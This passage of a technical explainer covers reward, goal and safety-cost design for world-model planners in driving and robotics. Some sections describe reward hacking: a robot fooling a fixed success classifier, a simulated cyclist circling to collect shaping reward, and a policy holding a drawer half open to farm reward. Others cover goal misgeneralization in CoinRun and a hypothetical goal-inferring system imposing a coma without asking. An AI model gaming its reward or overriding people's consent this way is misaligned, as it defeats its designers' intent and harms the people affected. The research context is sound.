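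This reward measures how familiar a situation is, not how dangerous it is. Leaving the road may get a low reward because the training videos rarely show it, but an unusual, harmless manoeuvre could get a low reward for the same reason. Adding many videos of cars leaving the road would make the outcomes easier to predict, and so could raise the reward for leaving it.

High video quality also doesn't show that a model predicts departures from the road correctly. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* lists Vista with a Fréchet video distance of 89.40, compared with 135.13 for its own single-camera model. A lower value means that the generated videos resemble real ones more closely, but the real videos in this test are ordinary drives, so a model could score well without predicting any departure correctly.

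### Too few departures in the recordings

Companies collect road data with careful drivers, and *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* lists collisions and road departures among the events that such data rarely contains. Ha and Schmidhuber did not have this problem because they steered their car at random, so it soon ended up on the grass.

The shortage of off-road examples affects every part of the system. Training does little to make the encoder preserve the difference between a tyre on the line and one beyond it. The dynamics model has few examples of how a car moves on grass or over a kerb, and the reward model has few failures from which to learn the penalty. A simulator can supply more labels for the reward model, but these don't fix the encoder or the dynamics model.

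DreamerAD's simulator can label 256 trajectories at eight moments on eight criteria, which gives 16,384 labels for a single scene. Using only 20% of the training data lowered the extended score from 87.7 to 87.5, so the number of labels was probably not the main limit. But no camera recorded these trajectories, and their images come from a world model that learned mostly from normal driving.

Deliberately varied trajectories can provide the missing images. Xiaomi's developers use CARLA, a driving simulator, to repeat the same route with the same traffic and weather while disturbing the behaviour of their own car. In other runs, they disturb a second car nearby instead. If two recordings differ only in the car's behaviour, the world model can learn the consequences of that behaviour. However, simulated roads look different from real ones, and the recordings cover a limited range of situations.

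For more variety, the developers also start from 10,000 real driving clips and use video generators to add hazards from written descriptions. People check the results and discard poor or inconsistent ones. The remaining videos may still contain the generators' mistakes about how a car behaves off the road, since a video can look plausible even when its physics is wrong.

These additions are small. Roughly 78,000 of the Xiaomi model's about 12.6 million training clips, or 0.6%, come from simulators, video generators and public footage of rare events. Its final training stage uses none of the 78,000.

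Selim and colleagues' system works from maps and vehicle positions, so they vary recorded trajectories without generating images. They shift the car away from its recorded state and construct a path that rejoins the human's route after two seconds. The resulting 12,108 examples make up 1.6% of their data. Because every constructed path returns to the route, these examples can teach a policy how to recover from a deviation, but not what happens when recovery fails.

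Exploration lets the agent find the missing situations for itself. Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *InDRiVE*, train a DreamerV3-style agent in CARLA with several small networks that each predict the next latent state. The only reward during this first phase is their disagreement:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathrm{Var}_k\left[\hat z_{t+1,k}^{(i)}\right]$$

The latent state has $d = 1{,}024$ entries, and the variance is taken across the networks $k$ for each entry. If half of the networks predict a probability of 0 for an entry and the other half predict 1, the variance is 0.25. If they all predict 0.5, the variance is 0, even though the outcome is uncertain. The reward therefore steers the agent toward places where more data could improve the predictions, while Vista's reward would steer it away from them. Once the networks agree about what happens when the car leaves the road, the agent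 no longer earns this reward for leaving it.

After 500,000 steps of exploration, Khanzada and Kwon freeze the world model and train a reward head and a driving policy for 10,000 more steps. For lane following, the reward includes a lane-keeping penalty with a weight of 2 and a collision penalty with a weight of 30. For collision avoidance, the weights are 1 and 80. They report that exploration made the agent more robust in an unfamiliar town and that the agent learned to avoid collisions with little additional training.

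Such exploration would be too dangerous on a public road. The simulator also makes the road easier to recognise. Khanzada and Kwon's agent receives images in which CARLA has coloured every pixel by object type, instead of ordinary camera images, and the road has its own colour.

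## Recognising that a goal has been reached

A car can stay on the road for hours without getting to its destination, so a reward also needs a test for reaching the goal. That test depends on how a person specifies the goal.

### Four ways to specify a goal

Suppose a robot arm has to open a drawer. A person could specify the goal with a photograph of the open drawer, recordings that end with the drawer open, the sentence "open the drawer", or a condition such as "the drawer is open by at least 12 centimetres".

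A photograph of the goal is easy to take, but it specifies too much. It fixes the lighting, the posture of the arm and the position of every other object on the table. Suppose the goal is to open a drawer, and the photograph shows a red cube on the left that is now on the right. The latent state consists of image patches, and each patch that differs from the photograph adds 1 to the cost. The closed drawer differs in 10 patches. The cube differs in 12, six where it now stands and six where the photograph shows it. Opening the drawer and ignoring the cube leaves a cost of 12, while moving the cube and leaving the drawer shut leaves a cost of 10, so the planner moves the cube.

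A change in lighting can also prevent the agent from recognising that it has reached the goal. If the change adds the same amount to every candidate plan's cost, the planner still picks the right plan, but the distance to the goal may never fall below the threshold set under the old lighting.

Success examples can vary the light and the cube to show that neither matters, but they can't show which of their shared features define the goal. If the gripper is touching the handle at the end of every recording, "drawer open" and "drawer open with the gripper on the handle" fit the examples equally well. A sentence describing the goal can omit the cube without any examples, but it doesn't specify how far the drawer must come out, and another model has to connect the words to latent states.

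A condition on variables is the most exact of the four. But a robot with only a camera has to decode those variables from its latent state, and the decoded values may be too rough for the test, as the hand position was for the cube-stacking arm. The test also covers only the variables in the condition, so an open drawer with a broken handle would pass.

### Training a success classifier

Chandra, Nematollahi and colleagues (2025), in *DiWA*, use success examples to give a reward to a world model that has none. Their world model is similar to Dreamer and learned from six hours of "play", in which people steered a simulated arm around a table with a drawer, a slider and two lights, without a set task. For each task, they then train a success classifier:

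1. Collect 50 demonstrations and mark the frames in which the task is complete.
2. Run the frames through the frozen encoder. Each becomes a latent state of 2,048 numbers, half of which carry a memory of earlier frames.
3. Take the states after completion as positives and a random 15% of the remaining frames as negatives.
4. Train two small networks together. One maps latent states into a new space, where a contrastive loss draws matching examples together and pushes the others apart. The other takes a point in that space and outputs the probability of success.
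5. Freeze the classifier and use its output as the reward in imagined rollouts:

$$R(z_t, a_t) = C(\hat z_{t+1})$$

The robot's policy is a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into a short sequence of actions through many small corrections. It first learns to imitate the 50 demonstrations, then improves through reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts.

*Dream to Remember* (Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues, 2026) reuses these classifiers but rounds their output, so the reward for each step is 1 if the classifier predicts success and 0 otherwise. It also ends the rollout once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.90, which keeps rollouts short and stops the agent from collecting reward after the task is done.

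Under these rules, a probability between 0.5 and 0.90 earns a reward without ending the rollout. A policy that opens the drawer fully and reaches a probability of 0.95 earns 1 for that step and ends the rollout, while one that holds the drawer half open at a probability of 0.7 for ten steps earns 10. In theory, the reward therefore favours the half-open drawer if the classifier is unsure about it. An extra loss term makes such behaviour less likely by keeping the actions close to the original policy's.

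On validation frames for eight tasks, the classifiers of Chandra and colleagues had an average precision of 0.89 (89% of their detections were real successes) and a recall of 0.98 (they found 98% of the successes). An ordinary image classifier trained on the same demonstrations had the same recall but a precision of 0.41. Chandra and colleagues attribute the higher precision to the way the latent states capture change over time. But the encoder had also learned from about 500,000 steps of the same scene, which may explain part of the difference.

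### Results of practising in imagination

Training on five million imagined steps per task raised the average success rate from 55% to 84%. The largest gain was in turning off the lightbulb (36% to 77%) and the smallest in opening the drawer (58% to 74%). The simulator determined whether each attempt succeeded, so the classifier's errors could not inflate these rates. A comparison method trained in the simulator, with the true success signal and the same encoder, needed 118,000 to 495,000 steps per task to do equally well. Chandra and colleagues also report substantial gains on a real arm in three tasks, after training a world model on four hours of real play.

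They then trained a world model whose latent states could be decoded into the state of the scene, and replaced the classifier with a reward rule applied to the decoded values. This often worked better than a classifier on the same kind of world model, so the classifier probably accounts for some of the remaining failures. But training such a world model requires the true state of the scene, which is why their main version uses only images.

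Tharwat and colleagues leave the diffusion policy unchanged and train a small steering network that chooses the noise from which the policy starts. Training a separate network for each of the eight simulated tasks raised average success from 63.7% to 79.8%. A single network that learned all eight in sequence ended at 74.8%. On a real robot arm, success on three tasks rose by 40, 20 and 30 percentage points, with 20 trials for each.

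The same classifiers helped much less when a planner used them to choose among actions sampled from the unchanged policy. The planner imagined the outcome of each action and executed one of the actions with the highest predicted success. It reached 65.1%, barely above the original policy. Tharwat and colleagues point out that the planner can only choose from what the policy proposes. The predicted success probabilities may also barely differ when all the candidates are still far from the goal.

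### Why one world model got no classifier

In a second set of experiments, Tharwat and colleagues used A2World, a model that other researchers had trained on 2.1 million real robot trajectories. It had also been trained on four groups of tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, but not on the eight new tasks that the robot had to learn. To test whether A2World was accurate enough for the robot to practise in, Tharwat and colleagues had it predict the images for the actions in real demonstrations of the new tasks. Policies that imitated the real recordings succeeded in 74.9% of trials, compared with 19.6% for policies that imitated the predicted ones. On the four familiar groups, the difference was a few percentage points.

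They therefore trained no success classifier for A2World. Even a perfect classifier would have rewarded the wrong actions, because the states it classified would not have been the ones those actions produce. Instead, the robot learned the new tasks in the simulated environment, with the benchmark's own success signal.

A2World still helped prevent the steering network from forgetting earlier tasks. It generated rollouts of those tasks, and an extra loss kept the network's behaviour on them the same. This method needs no reward. Average success on the new tasks rose from 10.4% to 74.9%, compared with 16.9% without these rollouts. A world model can thus be accurate enough to produce typical states of a task but too inaccurate to compute a reward.

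### When successes are rare

A precision of 0.89 on validation frames does not carry over to imagined rollouts, because precision depends on how common successes are. If $p$ is the share of states that are successes, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate (the share of other states that the classifier wrongly accepts), then the share of detections that are real is

$$P(\text{success}\mid\text{detection}) = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

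Suppose one state in 1,000 is a success, and a classifier detects every success but has a false-positive rate of 1%. Among 100,000 states, it detects all 100 successes and wrongly accepts 999 of the 99,900 other states, so only 100 of its 1,099 detections, or about 9%, are correct.

The classifiers used by Chandra and colleagues may have a false-positive rate higher than 1%. If half of the validation frames were successes, a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.98 would imply a false-positive rate of 12%. At that rate, if only one state in 1,000 were a success, less than 1% of detections would be correct.

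This is one reason to start from a policy that already succeeds fairly often. If 10% of all states are successes, 92% of the detections by the classifier with the 1% false-positive rate are correct. Requiring two detections in a row also helps. If errors were independent, the chance of two false detections would be 0.01%, and even with one success in 1,000 states, about 91% of the double detections would be correct. But neighbouring states look alike, so a classifier that is wrong about one is often wrong about the next, and the gain would be smaller.

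False positives also interfere with the rule that ends a rollout. At a false-positive rate of 1% per step, again assuming independent errors, 63% of 100-step rollouts would contain at least one false positive. If those detections exceed the confidence limit, most rollouts will end before the robot has done anything useful.

### When a policy trains against a fixed classifier

These calculations treat false positives as chance errors, but reinforcement learning makes them more frequent because it reinforces whatever the classifier scores highly. Robohub describes a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker. The classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 although the object was not on the marker. The robot had learned an unusual way of moving its arm, and the classifier's training data contained no negative examples of that kind. Planners also find states that the classifier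 wrongly scores as successes, because they search for action sequences with high scores.

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, responded by retraining the classifier along with the policy. In outline, their method, VICE, works as follows:

1. A person supplies examples of successful outcomes.
2. The policy trains for a while on the classifier's current output.
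3. The states that the policy visits become new negative examples.
4. The classifier trains on the person's examples and the new negatives, and the cycle repeats.

In the robot example, the peculiar arm position would soon appear among the negatives and lose its high score. Genuine successes by the policy also become negatives, which seems self-defeating. But they resemble the person's examples, so the classifier gets both labels for them. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the best possible output for a state $s$ is

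$$C(s) = \frac{p_{\text{examples}}(s)}{p_{\text{examples}}(s) + p_{\text{policy}}(s)}$$

where the two terms are the shares of that state among the examples and among the policy's states. Suppose a kind of success makes up 20% of the examples. While the policy reaches it in only 1% of its states, the output is 0.95. Once the policy reaches it in 20% of its states, the output is 0.5. A trick that never appears in the examples gets 0 however often the policy uses it. The reward therefore still ranks success above the trick, but a rule that ends rollouts at a confidence of 0.90 would no longer recognise a task the policy has mastered.

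*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that VICE depends entirely on the positive examples supplied at the start. If they all show an open drawer in daylight, a drawer opened under a lamp may receive only negative labels, and retraining then teaches the classifier to reject a real success.

Chandra and Tharwat keep the classifiers fixed in their experiments. Retraining them on imagined states could stop them from giving high scores to states that look unlike a success, but it could not detect when the world model wrongly predicts that a drawer will open, because the predicted state looks exactly like the examples of success.

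*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm et al., 2026) applies the same cycle to rewards written as code. A language model reads expert and random recordings and writes Python functions that should give high values to the expert's states and low values to the rest. It revises the functions using the states they score incorrectly, and GRACE keeps the best ones. An agent then trains on the best function, and the states the agent visits become new negative examples. A person can read the resulting code and notice, for example, that a condition refers to the gripper when it should refer to the drawer.

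On four simulated walking tasks, agents trained on such functions (written with the language model Qwen3-Coder-30B) achieved 83% to 98% of the return of agents trained on the true reward. The search took about 2,000 calls to a language model per task. Walking has no final state to recognise, so these results are weak evidence about recognising goals. The functions also read state variables, which a robot with a camera would again have to decode from its images.

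### Measuring the distance to a described goal

A goal given as a sentence does not need new examples for every task, provided that a program can compare the sentence with the current state. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, do this for environments that describe themselves in text. In their method, StateFactory, a language model turns each observation into a list of objects with attributes, and turns the goal into a list of the same form. The reward is

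$$\hat r = \frac{1}{|\hat g|}\sum_{k\in \hat g}\ \max_{i\in\hat s}\ \mathrm{sim}(d_k, d_i)\cdot\psi(k,i)$$

For each object $k$ in the goal $\hat g$, the program looks for the best match $i$ in the current state $\hat s$. It multiplies the similarity of their names, $\mathrm{sim}(d_k, d_i)$, by the average similarity of their attributes, $\psi(k,i)$. The similarities come from a text-embedding model, which turns words into vectors so that words with related meanings get nearby vectors.

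Semantic distance can disagree with step distance, just as latent distance can. An example with invented similarities is the goal "put a hot mug in the cabinet". A hot mug on the table matches in name (1) and temperature (1) but not in location (0.2), so its reward is 0.6. A cold mug in the cabinet matches in name and location, and its temperature scores 0.5 because embeddings often place "hot" and "cold" fairly close together. Its reward is 0.75, which is higher than the hot mug's even though it needs more steps, because the agent would have to take it out, heat it and put it back.

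To test such rewards, Shen and colleagues collected 2,454 recordings from five text environments, including household chores, school science experiments and online shopping. For expert recordings, the true reward rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal, and for random ones it stays at 0. The error measure depends on the correlation $\rho$ between predicted and true rewards:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

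It is 0 for perfect agreement, 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

| Reward model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Trained on one environment, tested on the same one | 0.29 |
| Trained on one environment, tested on the other four | 0.60 |
| Trained on all five | 0.28 |
| Language model asked to rate progress directly | 0.32 |
| StateFactory, no reward training | 0.30 |

The first two rows are averages of the errors that Shen and colleagues list for five separately trained models. They report that error increases by 138% in unfamiliar environments, whereas these averages give 109%, but the trained models do badly there by either figure. The model trained on shopping had an error of about 0.71 in three of the other four environments, so its predictions there were unrelated to progress.

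StateFactory is slightly more accurate than the language model that rates progress directly. It was better in three environments and worse in the block-stacking and text-adventure environments. Most of its accuracy comes from the way it breaks up the state. The error was 0.57 when the program compared the raw text with the goal, 0.43 with a summary of the state, 0.35 with a list of objects and 0.30 with separate attributes. Using a weak embedding model raised the error to 0.45.

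The rewards also helped an agent choose between several proposed actions. Its success rate rose from 34% to 56% on household chores, from 85% to 93% on block stacking and from 23% to 35% on science experiments. In all of these environments, objects are named in words. A world model that predicts latent vectors would have to convert them into a list of named objects, and errors in that conversion would affect the reward.

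### The goal and its indicator

A correct reward does not guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

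The reward function was correct in every state because it rewarded only getting the coin. But in training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" always earned the same reward, so the agent had no basis in the training data for learning one rather than the other. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever is easier. The agent's critic had learned another indicator, based on location.

An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it quite often, which can hide the error. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, and the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference may come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava, since it continued to the right after passing the coin.

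Training examples that separate the two goals help a great deal. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could also find them everywhere else. The levels already varied in layout and obstacles, but this had not prevented the problem.

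The same ambiguity can arise between two visual features. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Neither choice was wrong by the training reward, which didn't determine whether colour or shape was the goal.

A planner that scores its rollouts with the coin reward would avoid the CoinRun error, because it applies the reward again in every new level. A trained policy, such as that of Chandra and colleagues, no longer uses the reward once the robot is at work. But the planner's reward must still detect the coin in new levels, and a success classifier trained on the original levels might have learned to detect the wall beside it instead. Classifiers for robots face a similar risk if all their negatives come from earlier in the same demonstrations, because they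 can learn to rely on anything else that changes when the task is complete, such as the posture of the arm. Recordings in which the arm is in that posture while the drawer is still shut would separate posture from success.

### Looking for a person's goals inside the world model

All these methods need a person to provide the goal, whether in pictures, words or code. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) proposes to read it from the world model instead. A sufficiently good model of the world would also predict the behaviour of the people in it, and would therefore contain information about what they want. The proposal concerns a much more powerful future system, built like EfficientZero, a program that chooses actions by searching through the predictions of a learned model. It has four parts:

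1. A world model trains only on predicting observations.
2. An "Agentometer" and a program that recognises the operator (the person whose goals count) search the world model for the computation that represents this person. Their output is a set of possible policies for the operator, each with a probability.
3. A "Utiliscope" turns these policies into possible utility functions, which assign a value to each sequence of latent states.
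4. A search procedure picks the actions whose predicted results have the highest value.

The Utiliscope relies on a measure of intelligence. A policy $\pi$ counts as intelligent with respect to a utility function $U$ if few random policies $\pi'$ would do as well:

$$g(\pi\mid U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi'}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid\pi'] \ge \mathbb{E}[U\mid\pi]\,\Big]$$

A utility function is then more probable if it is simple and if the operator is good at achieving it:

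$$P(U\mid\pi) \propto 2^{-K(U)}\cdot 2^{\,g(\pi\mid U)}$$

Here $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $U$. Each additional bit has to halve the probability of matching the operator's success by chance.

If a driver on the one-way loop always turns from A to B, and a random driver does so half the time, then $g$ is 1 bit for the utility function "reach G". It is the same for "pass through B" and "stay out of the ditch", so the three can only be told apart by their simplicity. CoinRun has the same ambiguity. The proposal is meant to reduce it by using everything the world model predicts about the operator, including behaviour in hypothetical situations.

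The formula can also account for mistakes. If the driver skids once in a hundred laps, a utility function that values that skid needs extra bits to describe the exception. Treating the skid as an error lowers $g$ slightly but keeps the function simple, so with suitable weights this explanation scores higher.

The search for the operator is the biggest practical obstacle. Nobody knows how to list the computations inside a neural network, or how to replace one with another to see what a different policy would have achieved. The search might also find things that score as more intelligent than a person and have simpler goals, such as chess programs, evolution or thermostats, so the program that recognises the operator would have to be very reliable.

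Other difficulties remain even if the search succeeds. People may not behave enough like maximisers of any utility function, and maximising the simplest function that fits their behaviour could produce an outcome they would hate. Simplicity also depends on the world model's concepts, which may differ greatly from human ones. The measure of intelligence needs a set of situations in which to compare policies. Comparing them from the present onwards can be meaningless, for instance if the person is about to die, and averaging over all simple worlds favours policies that do well in unrealistic worlds.

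A commenter on the proposal raised a further problem. In a simplified version of the example, the system assigns a 60% probability to people wanting to spend their lives in a blissful coma. It values the coma at +100 if they want it and −100 if they do not, and leaving them alone at 0. Imposing the coma has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. Asking first, and leaving them alone if they refuse, is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60. But if the system treats its current average of 20 as the true value of the coma, whatever people answer, then asking is worth only 0.6 × 20 = 12, so it would impose the coma without asking. The search procedure must therefore treat the inferred utility function as an estimate that new evidence can correct.

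The proposal's three authors tested the formula only on a very small example, and they became less optimistic while writing. One came to think the main problem was unintended goals inside the learned parts of the system, and another concluded that an architecture like EfficientZero was unlikely to lead to general intelligence.

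## Combining distance, danger and goal terms into one objective

A planner has to combine the distance to the goal, the danger on the way and the test for arrival into a single ranking of its candidate plans. *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* points out that the cross-entropy method depends only on this ranking. Doubling one term of the cost can therefore change which plan the method chooses, although doubling the whole cost has no effect.

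### Sums, products, constraints and filters

Suppose a car can reach its destination by a safe route of 10 steps or by a shortcut of 8 steps with a 5% risk of ending off the road. Each step costs 1 point, and leaving the road costs 20. Designers combine such terms in four main ways:

| Method | Rule | What happens to the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Lowest value of steps + 20 × risk | It costs 9 against 10, so the car takes it |
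| Product | Highest value of $e^{-\text{steps}}$ × (1 if the risk is at most 1%, otherwise 0) | It scores 0 |
| Constraint | Fewest steps among plans with a risk of at most 1% | The planner never considers it |
| Filter | Fewest steps, followed by a separate check of each action | The planner chooses it and the filter blocks the turn |

The shortcut scores better in the sum because its expected penalty is only 1 point and it saves 2. A penalty of 50 would reverse the decision at a 5% risk, but the car would still accept a 3% risk to save the same two steps. Very large penalties also multiply the errors of the network that estimates the risk. With a penalty of 1,000, falsely estimating a 1% risk on a harmless route adds 10 points of penalty, and the car would make a nine-step detour to avoid it.

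Adding two estimates of the same quantity is less risky, though it doesn't always help. On PushT, *Progress-JEPA* (2026) reports 82.7% success for a blend of latent distance and Bai and Xiong's directed distance, no better than the 85.3% for latent distance alone.

A product works only with positive scores. If the return of a plan is −8 and the designer multiplies it by a 0.95 probability of staying on the road, the result is −7.6, and the danger has improved the score. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Shield*, start from a product that avoids this by turning the cost $J$ of a plan $\tau$ into a positive weight:

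$$p(\tau) \propto e^{-J(\tau)/\lambda} \times \mathbb{1}[\tau \text{ satisfies every constraint}]$$

The last factor is 1 or 0, so no saving in steps can make up for a violation. The PDM score for driving works in much the same way. If the factor were instead the probability of avoiding a violation, a 5% risk would make the logarithm of the weight $-J/\lambda + \ln 0.95$. This is a weighted sum again, and for $\lambda = 1$ the risk would count only as much as 0.05 extra steps. But with the 0-or-1 factor, if every candidate violates a constraint, all the weights are 0 and the planner has no basis for choosing.

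A constraint excludes the shortcut whether it saves 2 steps or 200. However, risk below the limit doesn't affect the objective, so the car would accept a 0.9% risk to save a single step. Over 100 independent trips at that risk, it would have about a 60% chance of leaving the road at least once.

A filter works with any controller, and in Nakamura and colleagues' block-toppling test it prevented more accidents than a penalty did. But a planner that has no information about the filter may propose the same blocked turn after every override and never reach the goal.

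### Penalty and shield in a car park

Kim and colleagues compared a penalty with a filter on three tasks, with 96 scenarios each: parking a car, parking a tractor with a trailer, and parking a car in a photorealistic reconstruction of a real car park. All versions used a frozen LeWorldModel. The penalty version used the latent rollout to predict the smallest clearance to any obstacle, and added a large penalty if that clearance was negative.

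The full system uses what Kim and colleagues call a shield, which is a filter inside the planner:

1. The planner draws candidate action sequences, and the world model rolls them out. A small network turns each rollout into predicted positions and angles of the vehicle.
2. Around each predicted path, the program draws a tube to allow for prediction errors. It sets the width by conformal prediction, using 1,000 held-out recordings, so that the tube should contain the whole true path with a probability of at least 95%.
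3. The program tests longer and longer openings of each candidate, each followed by braking to a stop. It keeps the longest opening for which every position in the tube is clear of obstacles.
4. The planner averages the shortened candidates, giving more weight to those with a lower cost, and repeats the process for several rounds. It then applies the shield to the final average.

The last check is necessary because an average of safe plans can be unsafe. If one candidate passes a pillar on the left and another passes it on the right, their average drives into it. Shortening the candidates before scoring them also prevents all the weights from being 0, provided the vehicle can brake safely from where it is now.

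| Version | Car | Tractor and trailer | Car, photorealistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on predicted clearance | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% |
| Full system without the shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
| Shield without the tube | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| Full system | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |

The table shows success rates. With the penalty, 36.5%, 41.7% and 12.5% of runs ended in a collision, a jackknifed trailer or a vehicle outside the permitted area. The full system had no such failures in 288 runs, though its true failure rate could still be about 1%.

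The gap between the first and last rows overstates the advantage of a shield over a penalty, because the two versions also predict different quantities. In a fairer test, removing only the shield raised the share of unsafe runs for the tractor and trailer from 0% to 34.4%. The 95% figure covers errors in predicted motion but not errors in the obstacle map that another network decodes from the image, and it applies to a plan only if that plan resembles the calibration recordings.

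### Allowing for errors in a constraint

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, build the danger term into the planner as a constraint. They train a classifier $c$ on a frozen encoder, with positive scores for permitted states, and require at every step $k$ of the plan

$$c(\hat z_k) \ge \eta + \tau_k$$

The threshold $\eta$ allows for mistakes by the classifier. The second margin, $\tau_k$, allows for prediction errors that have built up by step $k$. They tested the method on a two-joint arm with a forbidden range of angles, a gripper that had to stay below 9 centimetres, and two arms that had to move a rope around an obstacle. The shares of safe runs, out of about 35 per entry, were:

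| Method | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| No danger term | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Latent safety filter | 100% | 0% | 37% |
| Constraint without $\tau_k$ | 100% | 31% | 69% |
| Constraint with $\tau_k$ | 100% | 94% | 100% |

The filter's results are weak evidence for constraints, because Nath and colleagues trained the filter themselves as a comparison method, and on the rope task its value function failed to separate safe states from unsafe ones. A constraint with the same errors would also have failed. The last two rows are more informative because they use the same planner and classifier and differ only in the allowance for errors. In this study and the parking tests, safety depended at least as much on that allowance as on the form of the objective.

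### Rewarding progress without changing the best policy

A distance term can cause bad behaviour even when nothing dangerous is nearby. Because a reward given only at the goal is sparse, designers often add a reward for getting closer. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes an early case in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

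The one-way loop has the same flaw if the car earns a point for each step closer to G and loses nothing when it moves away. The car then earns 3 points on every lap, for moving from A to B, B to C and C to G, no matter how many laps it makes.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which additions are safe. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, to every state, and adds to the reward of each move

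$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential-based shaping. A natural potential on the loop is minus the step distance to G. The distances from S and X are infinite, so the designer has to cap them, here at 10:

| Move | Potential before | Potential after | Added reward, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Added reward, $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −3 | −2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| B to C | −2 | −1 | 1.1 | 1 |
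| C to G | −1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| G to A | 0 | −3 | −2.7 | −3 |
| A to S | −3 | −10 | −6.0 | −7 |
| S to X | −10 | −10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| X to X | −10 | −10 | 1.0 | 0 |

At $\gamma = 1$, a full lap adds up to zero, so driving in circles no longer pays. The general proof takes one line. When the agent adds up the extra rewards along any path, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and all but the first cancel:

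$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

This holds for $\gamma$ below 1 and finite potentials, which is why the cap is needed. The total depends on where the agent starts, not on what it does, so shaping changes the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best. Klassen notes that the same identity preserves near-optimal policies. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change to the reward other than this shaping or multiplication by a positive number can make a worse policy look best in some environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this by working out, for each particular task, all the changes that leave its best policies unchanged.

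The table shows that shaping does not keep the car out of the skid. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the car loses 6 points when it turns from A into S, but it then earns 1 point per step at S and X forever. Discounted back to A, these later points are worth 9, so the total is −6 + 9 = 3, the same as for endless laps of the loop. The penalty for a wreck therefore has to be part of the original reward, because shaping cannot supply it.

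If the episode ends at X, the potential must be 0 after the end to get the same result, so the final move is worth 10 points instead of 1. Without this, the skid totals −5.1 and the car's preferences change, perhaps in the direction the designer wanted, but the guarantee no longer holds.

Shaping speeds up learning. If the potential equals the true value of each state, the best action has an average shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative average, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential as its estimate of value. A learned distance used as the potential is therefore only a first guess, which later experience can correct. An error in it slows training, whereas the same error in a planner's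 objective leads directly to a bad plan.

For a planner with a fixed horizon of $H$ steps, the sum stops early. With $\gamma = 1$ and minus the distance as potential, it is

$$\Phi(\hat z_H) - \Phi(z_0) = d(z_0, z_g) - d(\hat z_H, z_g)$$

The starting distance is the same for all candidates, so this ranks them exactly as the usual terminal cost does. Adding up the distance at every step is a different objective, and which of the two works better varies. The summed distance ruined Yu and Ye's results on Cube, but *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) reports that a terminal cost alone did far worse than an average over the rollout.

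### LeCun's division of the roles

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposed a complete agent in which separate parts handle immediate costs and their long-term consequences. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six modules: perception, a world model, short-term memory, an actor that proposes actions, a configurator that prepares the other modules for a task, and a cost module.

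The cost module has a hard-wired intrinsic cost, which measures immediate discomfort such as damage to the robot, and a trainable critic, which predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. On the loop, a designer would write an intrinsic cost that is high at X, and the critic would learn that S leads there. The designer would therefore not have to work out the consequences of each state by hand. The intrinsic cost corresponds to a failure classifier, and the critic to a safety value.

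Both parts contribute to a single number, so a large gain elsewhere could outweigh a danger. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) separates the two parts more clearly. A task objective measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal. Guardrail objectives are fixed safety terms that apply to every state of the predicted trajectory and at every level of a plan. In LeCun's example of a journey from New York to Paris, one level plans the trip to the airport and the flight, another plans how to get down to the street and find a taxi, and both levels have guardrails.

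The lecture still describes the agent as minimising all these objectives, so a guardrail with a finite penalty has the same weakness as any weighted sum. LeCun also mentions planning for the worst case instead of the average. This would remove the weakness in the earlier example, because the shortcut's total would be 8 + 20 = 28 points, far more than the safe route's.

Researchers have built several of these parts, though mostly in separate systems:

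- **Task objective.** The latent distance to a goal image, as in *V-JEPA 2*, already plays this role.
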